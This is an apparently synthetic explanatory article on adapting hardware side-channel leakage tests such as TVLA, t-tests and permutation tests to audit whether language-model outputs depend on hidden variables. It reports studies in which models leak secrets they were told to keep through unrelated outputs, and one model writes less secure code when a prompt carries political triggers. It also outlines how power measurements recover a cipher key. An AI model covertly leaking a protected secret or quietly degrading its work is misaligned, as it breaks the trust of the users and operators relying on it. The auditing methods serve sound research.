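# Using side-channel leakage tests to detect hidden dependence in AI model outputs

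## What leakage tests do, and the question they would answer about a model

A side channel is a physical by-product of computation, such as power use or timing, that can reveal secret data. Laboratories that certify smart cards and other cryptographic hardware look for side channels before the devices go on sale. Many use a statistical procedure called Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which the security company Cryptography Research published in 2011. They use it to check whether measurements of a device differ when the data inside the device differ, rather than to extract a secret.

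Large language models raise a similar question because their prompts often contain information that should not affect the answer, such as the user's name in a question about tax law or a password the model has been instructed to keep secret. A reader can seldom tell from a single answer whether such information affected it. Hardware evaluators have long experience finding small dependences in noisy data, and some of their methods may work on text.

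### How power use gives away a key

A transistor draws current when it switches, and which transistors in a chip switch depends partly on the numbers the chip is handling. In *Introduction to differential power analysis*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011) show how this affects the current drawn by a smart card running AES-128, a standard cipher with a 128-bit key. They recorded 4,000 traces, each a series of measurements taken during one operation, in this case the encryption of a different random text under the same key.

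Early in the cipher, the card combines one byte of the text with one byte of the key and looks the result up in a fixed table. The researchers knew the key, so they could compute what the table returned each time and sort the traces by the last bit of that value. At the moment of the lookup, the traces with a 1 averaged 116.9 units of power (standard deviation 10.7), and those with a 0 averaged 121.9 (standard deviation 9.7). The two ranges overlap too much to determine the bit from a single measurement, but the averages differ.

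An attacker guesses the key one byte at a time. A byte has 256 possible values. For each guess, the attacker computes the bit the card would have produced if the guess were right, sorts the traces into two groups by that bit, and subtracts one group's average from the other's. If the guess is wrong, the bit has little to do with what the card computed, and the difference stays close to zero. The right guess produces a visible spike, which appeared at the value 103 for this card's first byte. The attacker can use the same traces for all sixteen bytes, so finding the key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of a search through 2¹²⁸ keys.

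### From a list of attacks to one test

Evaluators at first judged a device by attacking it. Under the Common Criteria and EMVCo certification schemes, laboratories still try all the most effective attacks in the literature. Whitnall and Oswald, in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, call this unsustainable because the list of attacks keeps growing and it is hard to predict which ones matter for a given device.

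*A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation*, by Goodwill, Jun and colleagues at Cryptography Research, bases TVLA on the fact that side-channel attacks all need measurements that depend on some sensitive value inside the computation. An evaluator can test for that dependence directly, without mastering each new attack, and a device can fail even if nobody has extracted its key. The team got repeatable results on three versions of AES within its goal of six hours. ISO 17825, an international standard for testing cryptographic modules, later made TVLA its only required test against attacks of this family on ciphers such as AES. However, an attacker may not be able to use a dependence that the test finds.

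A leakage test relies on an ordinary hypothesis test, whose null hypothesis is that the sensitive value has no influence on the measurements. In the smart card example, an evaluator might have only 50 traces for each value of the bit, with the averages and spreads given above. The gap between the averages is 5.0 units. Because the readings are noisy, this gap would vary from one experiment to the next, typically by about √(10.7²/50 + 9.7²/50), or 2.04 units, which is its standard error. If the bit had no influence, about 1.6% of such experiments would still show a gap of 5.0 units or more in either direction. This percentage is the p-value. In *Hypothesis testing for leakage assessment in side channel analysis*, Buhan (2023) warns against the common mistake of reading the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

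The evaluator chooses a threshold beforehand, often 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. The threshold is also the rate of false positives that the evaluator accepts. At 5%, one test in twenty on a device that leaks nothing will report a dependence. More data help to separate chance from leakage. With all 4,000 traces, roughly 2,000 for each value of the bit, the same gap of 5.0 units is more than fifteen standard errors, which is too large to attribute to chance.

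Collecting more traces makes the p-value smaller but doesn't make the leak larger. Evaluators measure the leak's size with an effect size, commonly Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation. Here d is 5.0/10.2, or 0.49, about what the psychologist Jacob Cohen called a medium effect. A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a dependence of a given size when one exists. For an effect of 0.49 and a threshold of 5%, a test detects the dependence less than one time in five with 10 traces of each kind, about two times in three with 50, and more than nine times in ten with 100.

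A negative result from 10 traces is therefore very weak evidence that there is no leak. Buhan tells students to write that they "fail to reject" the null hypothesis, never that they accept it. Whitnall and Oswald make the same point about certification: a test may or may not find evidence of a leak, but it can't prove that there is none. They also warn that a large enough sample will reveal differences too small to matter.

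### An answer is one draw from a distribution

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking a token at random according to those probabilities, and repeating the step. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* that this randomness complicates the most natural experiment, which is to ask a question, change a detail of the prompt, ask again and compare the answers. The two answers may differ because of the change or because of the random sampling, and we can't tell which from a single pair.

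To fix this, they state the null hypothesis in terms of output distributions instead of answers. A model's output distribution gives the probability of each possible response to a prompt, and the null hypothesis is that the original and altered prompts have the same distribution. The number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length, so nobody can write out the full distribution, and an auditor estimates it from repeated answers.

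Collecting many pairs of answers does not help if the auditor only counts how often the two answers in a pair disagree. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) shows why with a small example. Suppose an attack on an AI system succeeds with probability 0.5 under one condition and 0.6 under another. One run from each condition will disagree with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, but two runs under the first condition also disagree half the time. The expected disagreement rate is therefore the same with and without the change, whereas enough runs would reveal the difference between the 50% and 60% success rates. A single changed outcome proves a dependence only when the operator has made the system fully deterministic, so that reruns are identical.

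### Non-interference and hidden conditioning

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced non-interference, a computer security definition of what it means for an input to make no difference. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) restates it for a system whose inputs and outputs are divided into high (secret) and low (public). The system has non-interference if any two sequences of inputs with the same low part produce the same low outputs, whatever the high inputs were. If the system behaves randomly, the low outputs must instead have the same probability distribution.

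Applied to a language model, let u stand for everything in the prompt that may properly shape the answer, and let h and h′ be two values of the hidden variable, the input or context feature whose influence is in question. Non-interference then requires, for every possible response y,

P(y | u, h) = P(y | u, h′)

and it requires this for every u and every pair of values. Hidden conditioning is a breach of this equality that the outputs do not disclose: they depend on a variable they should ignore, and nothing in them tells the reader so.

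Tschantz and colleagues proved two things about testing such a property from outside. First, interference exists exactly when the high input has a causal effect on the low output while the low inputs stay fixed, so an auditor can use the tools of experimental science, above all random assignment and significance tests. Second, any purely external analysis that ever reports interference can be wrong, because some possible system would have produced the same outputs regardless of its inputs. An auditor can therefore show only that interference is highly probable. Part of their difficulty was that the systems they had in mind, such as Google's advertising, change while the analyst probes them. This problem does not arise with a model that starts afresh with each prompt.

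The political content of a request for computer code is one variable that a model's output should perhaps ignore. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, wrote insecure code more often when the prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party probably considers sensitive. According to The Hacker News (2025), the rate was 19% without such triggers and 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The second figure needs caution because writers at Lawfare suspect that CrowdStrike picked out an especially bad result, given that it comes from one very specific scenario. They also quote written reasoning in which the model names Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, as a sensitive group before turning to the technical task, and in such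 cases the dependence is at least partly disclosed.

The order in which a judge receives its evidence is another such variable. Bounite and Iklassov had seven models decide whether to allow or block 98 actions proposed by an AI agent. When the same evidence was presented in a different order, six of the models changed their decisions on between 17% and 91% of the actions. The seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%.

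A language model with a secret in its prompt is the case most like a chip that holds a secret. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to keep a number secret, then gave them harmless, unrelated tasks. None of the models revealed the number in 160 direct requests. But the researchers also trained programs to infer the number from the answers to the harmless tasks, and these programs recovered a four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases.

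Some dependences are objectionable and others are acceptable, but a significance test doesn't distinguish between them. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, found that simulated users whose Google profile said "female" saw fewer advertisements from a career-coaching agency that promised large salaries. They also remark that many people would be comfortable with men and women seeing different advertisements for clothes. The auditor has to state the norm that makes the first case objectionable and the second acceptable before the test result means anything.

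### A protected attribute in the place of the secret

The best-worked example of applying non-interference outside security concerns discrimination. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Teuber and Beckert, 2023) considers a program P that takes a person's group g, such as gender or age band, and other information u, and returns a decision. The paper treats the group as secret and the other information and the decision as public. Non-interference then requires that changing only the group never changes the decision, so P(g₁, u) = P(g₂, u) for any two groups and every u.

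If group is statistically independent of the other information, u, then non-interference implies demographic parity, which means that each decision is equally likely in every group. This is because every group then has the same distribution of u, and under non-interference each value of u leads to the same decision in every group.

The converse does not hold, because a program can accept two groups at equal rates and still use group membership. Teuber and Beckert imagine two groups and two values of u, all equally likely, and a program that accepts group 1 when u is 1 and group 2 when u is 2. Each group has an acceptance rate of one half, so an auditor who compared only those rates would find nothing wrong. But moving any applicant to the other group while keeping u fixed flips the decision.

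Something similar happens in practice. Bounite and Iklassov varied the hash seed, a Python setting that in their case determined the order in which an AI agent saw its tools. A new seed changed up to 17% of an agent's individual results in a security benchmark, but the attacks' overall success rate moved by at most 5 points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. Comparing individual results while changing only the hidden variable in the prompt can reveal effects that comparing totals misses.

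Teuber and Beckert acknowledge that independence is a strong assumption. Age may influence where people live, and a credit score may use the postcode, so a program that never reads a person's age can still pass on its effect. They therefore add a causal model, an explicit account of how the attribute produces the other inputs, and ask what decision the same person would have received had the attribute been different. A program is counterfactually fair if the decision would always have been the same.

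Teuber and Beckert's car insurance example shows how much the verdict depends on this step. In their causal model, engine power depends on both the driver's gender and the driver's aggressiveness, while accident risk depends only on aggressiveness, which the insurer cannot observe. A program that uses only engine power is unfair in the counterfactual sense, because 36% of drivers would get a different decision if their gender changed. A program that also reads gender can subtract its effect on engine power, which makes the decisions fair. Plain non-interference would reverse both verdicts, since only the second program uses gender. The auditor has to supply and defend the causal model. Teuber and Beckert present theirs as illustrations and don't claim that the causes are real.

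Anyone who swaps the name in a prompt but leaves the address and phrasing unchanged faces the same choice. The swap isolates the effect of the name, so it does not measure the effect of everything that usually goes with the name.

Permitted exceptions are harder to formalise than they look. Teuber and Beckert originally claimed that if a program treats people alike within declared categories, then parity holds inside each category. Marco Favier found a counterexample, and a corrigendum withdraws the claim. In the counterexample, one category contains the members of group A for whom u is true and the members of group B for whom u is false. The program is allowed to decide on the basis of u, so it accepts every A in the category and rejects every B. Sorting people into categories created a correlation between group and u, which the proof had assumed was absent. The counterexample does not affect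 the link between plain non-interference and parity.

A dependence can also be right for one output and wrong for another from the same program. German employers deduct wage tax using a program the government publishes, which takes the employee's religion as an input because it also computes church tax. Religion should affect the church tax but not the wage tax. With 35 inputs, the program has far too many cases to test one by one, so Teuber and Beckert used Joana, a tool that analyses program code, on the versions from 2015 to 2023. The analysis proved that religion has no influence on the wage tax for any input. Teuber and Beckert leave extending such tools to machine-learning systems for future work, and an auditor who can only send prompts to a model must rely on samples and probabilities.

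### The two settings side by side

| | Leakage test on a chip | Test for hidden conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | A device running a cipher | A language model answering a prompt |
| What should make no difference | The secret: a key, or values computed from it | The hidden variable: a name, a password in the prompt, the order of evidence |
| One observation | A trace, often thousands of power readings | A response, a text of varying length |
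| Source of chance variation | Electrical noise, other activity in the device, measurement error | Random choice of tokens |
| Null hypothesis | The traces have the same mean and variance whatever the secret | The output distribution is the same whatever the hidden variable |

The two settings match least closely in the row for observations. A trace is a list of numbers, and evaluators align traces in time so that the thousandth reading of one corresponds to the thousandth reading of another. Responses are made of words, and the words of two responses don't line up this way. Power consumption is also a by-product of a smart card's work, so an evaluator can object to any dependence of the power on sensitive data. But a response is the model's product, and most of the prompt is supposed to shape it, so an auditor has to separate one illegitimate influence from many legitimate ones.

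Eavesdropping on a model's network traffic is also called a side-channel attack, but it is a separate problem. Microsoft has shown that someone who watches an encrypted chatbot conversation can often infer its topic from the sizes and timing of the data packets, without seeing the text. That leak is in the transmission, whereas hidden conditioning concerns the text that the intended reader receives.

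### What researchers have published

Two preprint searches and one web search in December 2026 found no published study that runs TVLA by name on the text a model writes. TVLA is widely used, as the survey *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) confirms, and it has been applied to AI hardware. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) applies TVLA's fixed-versus-random test, which compares measurements from one repeated input with measurements from varying inputs, to the power draw or electromagnetic emissions of chips that run neural networks. *Beyond TVLA* (2026) also uses physical traces, but proposes a different statistic for detecting side-channel leakage from neural networks.

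Separate studies use related statistics for text. Datta and colleagues provided an early model for this in their work on advertisements, where they trained a program to tell two groups of outputs apart, then tested on fresh data whether it beat chance. Rauba and colleagues compare repeated answers to an original and an altered prompt by their similarity in meaning. They use a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels many times to learn how large a difference chance alone produces. Bounite and Iklassov define "decision noninterference" for AI agents and judges in terms close to those of Goguen and Meseguer, but they apply it to verdicts such as "allow" or "block", not to free text.

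The most direct research concerns secrets that leak into writing. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories while under instructions not to reveal a secret word. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man on a spiral staircase who polishes a great lens above the Atlantic. In a two-choice test of stories by four models, readers chose correctly in 70.5% to 79.3% of the 420 trials per model, far above the 50% expected by chance.

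The study by Fairoze and colleagues is the closest counterpart to a leakage assessment, since it has a defined secret, repeated queries and outputs that never state the secret. However, it is an attack, and TVLA was meant to make such attacks unnecessary. Its headline figures are the best results across many prompt templates and several decoding programs. The researchers state openly that the attack requires the attacker to know the secret's length and the model's instructions to single out the value to protect. When the instructions only told the model to be discreet in general, the decoders recovered nothing.

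## The fixed-versus-random t-test, step by step

The TVLA procedure that Goodwill and colleagues published in 2011 specifies which data a laboratory should feed to a device, how to record the power use, what to compute and when to fail the device. Most of its rules prevent testers from either attributing a difference to sensitive data when something else caused it or missing a real leak. Someone testing a language model can make the same mistakes, so the reasons for the rules also matter here.

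### Choosing the inputs

To test an AES device, the laboratory loads a published key and uses it throughout. The device then encrypts two sets of inputs. The random set starts with a block of zeros, and each encrypted result becomes the next input. These inputs look random for statistical purposes, but any laboratory can reproduce them exactly. The fixed set is a single input that the device encrypts repeatedly.

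The key is the secret, but it stays fixed in this test. Changing the inputs changes the intermediate values that the device computes from the input and the key. If power use varies with those values, an attacker who knows the inputs may be able to recover the key, as the smart card attack showed.

Goodwill and colleagues chose a fixed input that produces at least one zero byte in a middle round of AES-128's ten rounds. They required the same of three related quantities, including the output of the cipher's lookup table. In many chips, power use rises with the number of 1s in the data. A random byte contains four 1s on average and a zero byte contains none, so a zero byte draws less power than the average random byte in these chips. A fixed byte with exactly four 1s would draw the same average power as the random bytes, and a comparison of averages would miss the leak. To find their input,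 the researchers started from a hash of the word "TEST0" and counted upwards until a value met all four conditions.

Jun and Rohatgi's *Is your design leaking keys?* describes a version of the test that does change the secret, for RSA, a cipher with a public and a private key. The laboratory records a baseline with one key and one encrypted message, then compares it with several other sets of recordings. One of these sets keeps the message and varies the key. Comparing the baseline with that set is the closest to an audit in which the question stays the same and only the user's name changes.

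### Collecting the traces

For a moderate security level, the procedure requires at least 5,000 encryptions and three hours of data collection. If the product limits how many operations an attacker can observe under one key, the laboratory keeps to the same limit. It also checks every encrypted result because the device may malfunction during the test.

The laboratory interleaves the fixed and random encryptions because the chip and the measuring equipment change temperature over several hours, which shifts the readings. If it recorded all the fixed traces in the morning and all the random ones in the afternoon, it could find a difference between the two sets even if the device leaked nothing. Interleaving spreads the drift over both sets.

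With strict alternation, every fixed encryption follows a random one and may pick up some after-effect of it. Laboratories can avoid this by choosing the order at random, as *Leakage Assessment Methodology* (Schneider and Moradi, 2015) recommends. *Leakage Detection with the χ2-Test* (Moradi, Richter and colleagues) follows that recommendation. *Simpler, Faster, and More Robust T-test Based Leakage Detection* (Ding, Chen and Eisenbarth, 2015) instead uses matched pairs of measurements. Environmental effects common to both measurements in a pair cancel when the evaluator subtracts one from the other.

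The laboratory must also align the traces in time. The vendor provides a signal that marks the start of the encryption. If there is no such signal, the laboratory has to align the traces by matching their shapes.

A test can miss a leak because of poor alignment, a disconnected wire, a probe that has moved, or an off-by-one error that matches each trace with its neighbour's data. Goodwill (2017), in *Avoiding Falsely Passing a Device in TVLA Testing*, therefore advises laboratories to distrust a pass unless the same equipment has detected a known leak. The encrypted output is a convenient known leak because devices generally don't protect it and it "leaks a lot". Laboratories can also switch off the device's protections and see whether a leak appears.

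### Computing t at every moment

The laboratory now has two sets of traces, A (fixed) and B (random). At each moment of the encryption it calculates

t = (X̄_A − X̄_B) / √(S_A²/N_A + S_B²/N_B)

where X̄ is a set's average reading at that moment, S its standard deviation and N the number of traces in it. The denominator is the standard error of the difference, so t is the gap between the averages measured in standard errors. The earlier smart card example, with 50 traces in each group, gives a t of about 2.4 in size.

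This is Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two sets have equal sizes or variances. The variances may well differ here, because the data vary in one set and stay constant in the other. A trace contains thousands of readings, so the test produces a curve of t values over time.

In the fixed-versus-random test, only the middle third of the encryption counts towards the result. The device handles the input at the beginning and the output at the end, and both differ between the two sets by design. A difference at either end is therefore little evidence of whether the device protects the key.

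### The threshold and the second experiment

A device crosses the threshold when t rises above 4.5 or falls below −4.5. This is much stricter than the usual 5% level. If a device leaks nothing, t will cross the threshold at a given moment in about seven tests out of a million. With fewer than 100 traces, the threshold depends on the sample sizes and standard deviations, so the laboratory has to calculate it separately for each moment.

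Even a strict threshold can produce a false positive somewhere along a trace with thousands of readings. Raising the threshold further would lower this risk but make real leaks harder to detect. Goodwill and colleagues instead require two independent experiments. The laboratory splits its fixed and random traces into halves, then computes one t curve from the first halves and another from the second. The device fails only if both curves cross the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction. A real leak should repeat in this way, but a chance crossing is unlikely to.

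### Specific and non-specific tests

The fixed-versus-random test is non-specific because it does not target any one intermediate value. The 2011 procedure adds 896 specific tests, which use only the random set. Since the laboratory knows the key and the inputs, it can calculate every intermediate value and sort the traces by any of them. For example, one test puts traces in group A if a certain bit of the lookup table's output is 0 and in group B if it is 1. The laboratory chooses which round to examine without telling the vendor. A device fails if it fails any one of the tests, specific or non-specific.

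Goodwill and colleagues tried the procedure on three devices running AES-128. The first was a smart card with no protection against side-channel attacks. The second was an unprotected design on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. The third was also on an FPGA but used masking, which combines sensitive values with random numbers during the computation. The table gives the largest t in each category of test. XOR compares two strings of bits and returns a 1 wherever they differ.

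| | Unprotected smart card | Unprotected FPGA | Masked FPGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 4 minutes | 50 minutes | 3 hours |
| Fixed versus random | 74.9 | Failed | Not run |
| Round input XOR round output, by bit | 4.17 | Failed | 3.72 |
| Lookup table output, by bit | 26.9 | 4.23 | 3.47 |
| Round output, by bit | 57.1 | 3.68 | 3.38 |
| Round output, first byte | 62.7 | Failed | 3.94 |
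| Round output, second byte | 62.3 | Failed | 3.46 |
| Verdict | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The two unprotected devices leaked in different ways. The smart card passed only the tests based on the XOR of a round's input and output, while the FPGA failed in that category and passed two others that the card failed. An evaluator who tested only one well-chosen intermediate value could have passed either device by mistake.

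The masked device's pass is weaker evidence than it looks because the laboratory could not run the fixed-versus-random test on it. The device's normal mode of use did not allow repeated encryption of the same data under the same key. Jun and Rohatgi later described a masked AES design on an FPGA that passed every specific test after three million encryptions but failed the fixed-versus-random test decisively. They collected about fourteen times as many encryptions as the three-hour sessions could provide, so the two results are not directly comparable, but their example shows that including the fixed-versus-random test can change whether a device passes.

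According to *Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA) for Side Channel Analysis in Conformance Testing* (Goodwill, 2015), non-specific tests combine many leaks and can fail a device before an attack on it is possible. Specific tests examine values that attackers can exploit, so they need roughly as many traces as an attack would. A failed specific test therefore gives the designer more information about what to repair.

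### Two fixed inputs

Some evaluators replace the random set with a second fixed input. This fixed-versus-fixed test removes the variation that random data add to the readings, and the average readings for two well-chosen inputs can differ more than those for one fixed input and a random set. Moradi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the test can then detect leakage with fewer traces.

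The result depends more heavily on the inputs chosen when both are fixed. Moradi and colleagues recorded traces for eight fixed inputs on a masked device and compared them in pairs. Different pairs revealed leaks in different parts of the trace, and some gave much stronger results than others. Finding no difference for one pair is therefore weak evidence that other pairs don't leak. Likewise, a model that treats two names alike may still treat a third differently.

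### What a comparison of averages misses

The null hypothesis covers both the mean and the variance, but the numerator of Welch's t contains only the means. If sensitive data change the spread of the readings but not their average, the test can't detect the effect.

Masking can produce this situation. In a simple form, the device splits a secret bit into two shares whose XOR equals the bit. For a secret 0, the shares are either 0 and 0 or 1 and 1, with equal probability. For a secret 1, they are 0 and 1 in either order. Suppose the device handles both shares at once and its power use equals the number of 1s, as in the simulations by Moradi and colleagues, but without the noise. A secret 0 then gives a reading of 0 or 2, which averages 1, and a secret 1 always gives a reading of 1. Because the averages are identical, more traces would not help a t-test on the raw readings, even though a single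 reading of 0 or 2 shows that the secret is 0.

The evaluator can solve this by first subtracting the average from each reading and squaring the result, which gives 1 every time for a secret 0 and 0 every time for a secret 1. A t-test on the squares then detects the difference. This is a second-order test, one of the higher-order extensions that Schneider and Moradi worked out. A third-order test similarly uses cubes and can detect a difference in how lopsided the readings are.

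Each of these tests examines one property of the distribution, and the leak may be spread over several. Moradi and colleagues therefore recommend adding Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares whole histograms. They illustrate it with two sets of readings that take the values 0 to 3:

| Reading | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 24 | 59 | 28 | 9 | 120 |
| Second set | 23 | 57 | 20 | 0 | 100 |

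If the sets came from the same distribution, we would expect each column to divide between them in the ratio 120 to 100. The test takes the difference between each actual count and this expected count, squares it, divides by the expected count and adds up the results. The total here is 8.64, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.035. Most of the total comes from the last column, where the first set has nine readings and the second has none. Welch's t-test on the same counts gives almost the same p-value, because the nine high readings also raise the first set's average. The chi-squared test has an advantage only when the distributions differ in shape but have similar averages.

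Their experiment on a real chip shows the chi-squared test's advantage. The chip ran PRESENT, a small cipher, with each value split into three shares. After five million traces, an ordinary t-test still found no leak. A third-order t-test found one with a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁰, and the chi-squared test did so with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁸. However, in simulations with moderate noise, the appropriate t-test needed fewer samples than the chi-squared test when the device used one or two shares, while the chi-squared test did better with four.

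### The Anderson-Darling alternative

A chi-squared test requires the evaluator to divide numerical readings into bins, and the result depends on the number of bins. *Beyond TVLA* avoids this choice by using the two-sample Anderson-Darling test, in a procedure called Anderson-Darling Leakage Assessment.

The evaluator takes n readings from each group, pools them and sorts all 2n from smallest to largest. Among the i smallest readings, let M_i be the number that came from the first group. If the groups have the same distribution, M_i should stay close to half of i all the way along. The test adds up the departures from that pattern:

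A² = (1/n²) Σ (2nM_i − ni)² / (i(2n − i)), for i from 1 to 2n − 1

The numerator is zero when M_i is half of i. The denominator is small near both ends of the sorted list, so differences among the lowest and highest readings count more. The researchers calculated that, at a single moment, an A² of 11.18 is as unlikely by chance as a t of 4.5, which let them compare the two tests on equal terms.

The researchers measured the power use of a microcontroller running part of a small neural network that recognises handwritten digits. The program computed one neuron, which multiplies each of 784 input values by a weight and adds the results. As a protection, it shuffled the order of the multiplications each time. The researchers varied the first input value and kept the other 783 constant. They collected 25,000 interleaved traces per group and analysed 108,300 points in time in each trace.

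In one fixed-versus-random comparison, t stayed below 4.5 throughout, while the Anderson-Darling statistic A² exceeded 11.18 at three moments. Three crossings are weak evidence on their own, because chance alone would produce about 0.7 on average across so many moments, and the study does not apply the two-experiment rule. A follow-up attack gives stronger evidence. The researchers picked the two most prominent peaks from each test's curve and used the readings there to look for the first weight. With up to 50,000 traces, they recovered the part of the stored weight that sets its order of magnitude using the Anderson-Darling peaks, but not using the t-test peaks.

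The hidden information was a weight inside the network. The experiment did not test whether the network's answers depended on anything they should ignore.

### A similar design applied to text

In *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?*, Köprü, Mashal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the mood of an irrelevant sentence carries over into the text a model writes next. They call this effect expression leakage.

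Each item in their data starts with a control prompt for the model to complete, such as "Her passion is". Three test prompts each add a sentence before it: a positive one about a heartfelt compliment from a stranger, a neutral one about a walk down a hallway, or a negative one about lost keys. The researchers wrote 60 such items by hand, with 180 test prompts, and built another 200 items automatically from web text. They generated ten completions per prompt with twelve small open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

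To score the completions, they kept the first sentence of each, removed any repetition of the prompt and gave the rest to a sentiment classifier. This separate model, trained on Twitter posts, estimates the probability that a text is positive, neutral or negative. A completion counts as a leak if the classifier gives it a higher probability than the control of having the added sentence's mood. If the mood had no effect, this would happen about half the time.

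The researchers then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which suits paired data that don't follow a normal distribution. It subtracts the control score from the test score in each pair, ranks the differences by absolute size, and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the added sentence made no difference, positive and negative differences would be equally likely at every rank, and the sum would be close to half the total of all the ranks. The researchers looked only for increases and set the significance level at 0.001.

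All twelve models had leak rates above chance on both sets of prompts, ranging from 65% to 77% on the handwritten prompts and from 61% to 82% on the automatic ones. Every p-value was below 0.00002. Negative sentences generally had a larger effect than positive ones. Larger models tended to leak less, although the three Llama models without instruction training showed no such trend on the handwritten prompts, with rates of 73%, 75% and 74%.

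Telling the models to ignore irrelevant information did not reliably reduce leakage. With this instruction, the leak rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 65% to 60% on the handwritten prompts but rose from 66% to 70% on the automatic ones. These results support the paper's abstract, which says that prompting cannot reduce the leakage, although the introduction lists prompting as a way to do so.

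This design matches the hardware procedure in several ways. The test and control prompts have the same ending, so comparing them works like a fixed-versus-fixed test. Pairing them removes differences between topics, much as Ding and colleagues' pairs remove environmental noise. The researchers set a strict threshold and generated repeated outputs. They also compared the classifier's judgements with those of human annotators, which serves a purpose similar to Goodwill's calibration signal.

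The study does not interleave its conditions. Interleaving would protect against a company updating a hosted model between batches of prompts, but the researchers had less need for it because they ran unchanging copies of the models on their own hardware. Two sets of prompts gave similar results, which is a useful replication, but it is not the same as repeating one experiment and requiring the same difference in the same place.

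The control also leaves some doubt about the cause, because test prompts contain an extra sentence and control prompts do not. Any preceding sentence, whatever its mood, might make a completion more like a story and therefore more emotional. The neutral prompts could have helped separate this effect from the effect of mood, but the researchers left them out of the leak rate. Whether a model should ignore the added sentence is also debatable. One model continued a passage about an angry phone call by having a painting reveal "a dark secret about her husband's past", which many readers would accept as reasonable storytelling.

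### Where text differs from traces

Welch's formula takes numbers, so an auditor first has to convert the text to numbers, and the conversion determines what the test can find. A sentiment score may register a gloomier answer but miss a change of topic, a worse recommendation or less secure code, so Köprü and colleagues also used embeddings to compare the meanings of the completions.

Alignment is harder to replace. Two answers to one prompt may make the same point in different places, or one may omit it, so an auditor cannot simply check whether two experiments differ at the same moment. Köprü and colleagues avoided this problem by reducing each completion to a single score, which left only one comparison per pair. However, the score cannot show which part of the answer changed.

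Repeating a measurement is also much faster and cheaper in hardware than with language models. The FPGA boards in the 2011 tests produced 20 traces per second, or 216,000 in three hours. Köprü and colleagues generated ten completions per prompt, each up to 128 tokens. Long answers from large commercial models take longer and cost more.

An auditor needs many different prompts as well as many answers to each, because repeating one prompt to a language model gives information about that prompt only. A name that doesn't affect the answer to a question about tax law may still affect the answer to one about medical treatment. A test of AES can rely more on a single fixed input, because AES scrambles its data so thoroughly that the device passes through many unrelated intermediate values, and some of them are likely to differ clearly from the average.

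## Turning text into something a test can compare

A language model seldom writes exactly the same long answer twice. It can choose any token in its vocabulary at each position, so a model with V tokens can write Vᴸ different responses of length L. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives a figure of about 5 × 10²⁵⁶ possible prompt-answer pairs for 25 prompts and 50-token answers.

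Most of those answers are gibberish, because only a few tokens are plausible at each position. But three plausible tokens at each of 50 positions would still allow 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, plausible answers, and an auditor collects perhaps a few hundred.

One way to compare two groups of answers is to count exact repeats within and between them. With enough data this would reveal any difference, but a small sample may contain no repeats. When Gao and colleagues tried it on Wikipedia passages, with 10 answers per prompt, it detected modified versions of a model in only 4% to 5% of trials. On programming problems it detected them in 16% to 77% of trials, probably because short pieces of code recur more often.

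Researchers therefore simplify the answers before comparing them. Published audits have used similarity scores, string matches, averaged embeddings and choices among tools. Each simplification makes some differences easier to detect and others impossible to detect. For all of them, researchers can compute p-values with a permutation test, which works the same way whatever the simplification.

### A permutation test by hand

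Suppose an auditor asks a model the same medical question eight times, four times with one user name in the prompt and four with another. A reader scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it recommends seeing a doctor. If the scores are 5, 7, 8 and 9 for the first name and 2, 3, 4 and 6 for the second, the averages are 7.25 and 3.75, a difference of 3.5.

If the name has no influence, the labels are arbitrary, and the same eight scores could just as easily have fallen to the two names in any other arrangement. There are 70 ways to choose which four scores go with the first name. The auditor works out the difference for each and counts how many are at least as large as the real one, in either direction. Only four are:

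| Scores given to the first name | Difference between averages |
|---|---|
| 6, 7, 8, 9 | 4.0 |
| 5, 7, 8, 9 (the real arrangement) | 3.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 6 | −3.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | −4.0 |

The p-value is 4/70, or 5.7%, so the auditor can't reject the null hypothesis at the 5% threshold. If the two names' scores had not overlapped at all, the p-value would have been 2/70, or 2.9%. With only three answers per name, there are 20 arrangements and the smallest possible p-value is 10%, so no result could meet the 5% threshold.

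The test requires only that, under the null hypothesis, every arrangement of the labels is equally probable, which statisticians call exchangeability. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. Exchangeability usually holds when an auditor generates each answer in a fresh conversation, but answers from one continuing conversation may influence each other.

Ten answers per name give 184,756 arrangements, so in practice a program tries B random shuffles instead of all of them. Rauba and colleagues calculate the p-value as (1 + c)/(1 + B), where c is the number of shuffles with a difference at least as large as the real one. The added 1s count the real arrangement, which keeps the p-value above zero. With 999 shuffles, the p-value can't fall below 0.001.

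### Similarity scores

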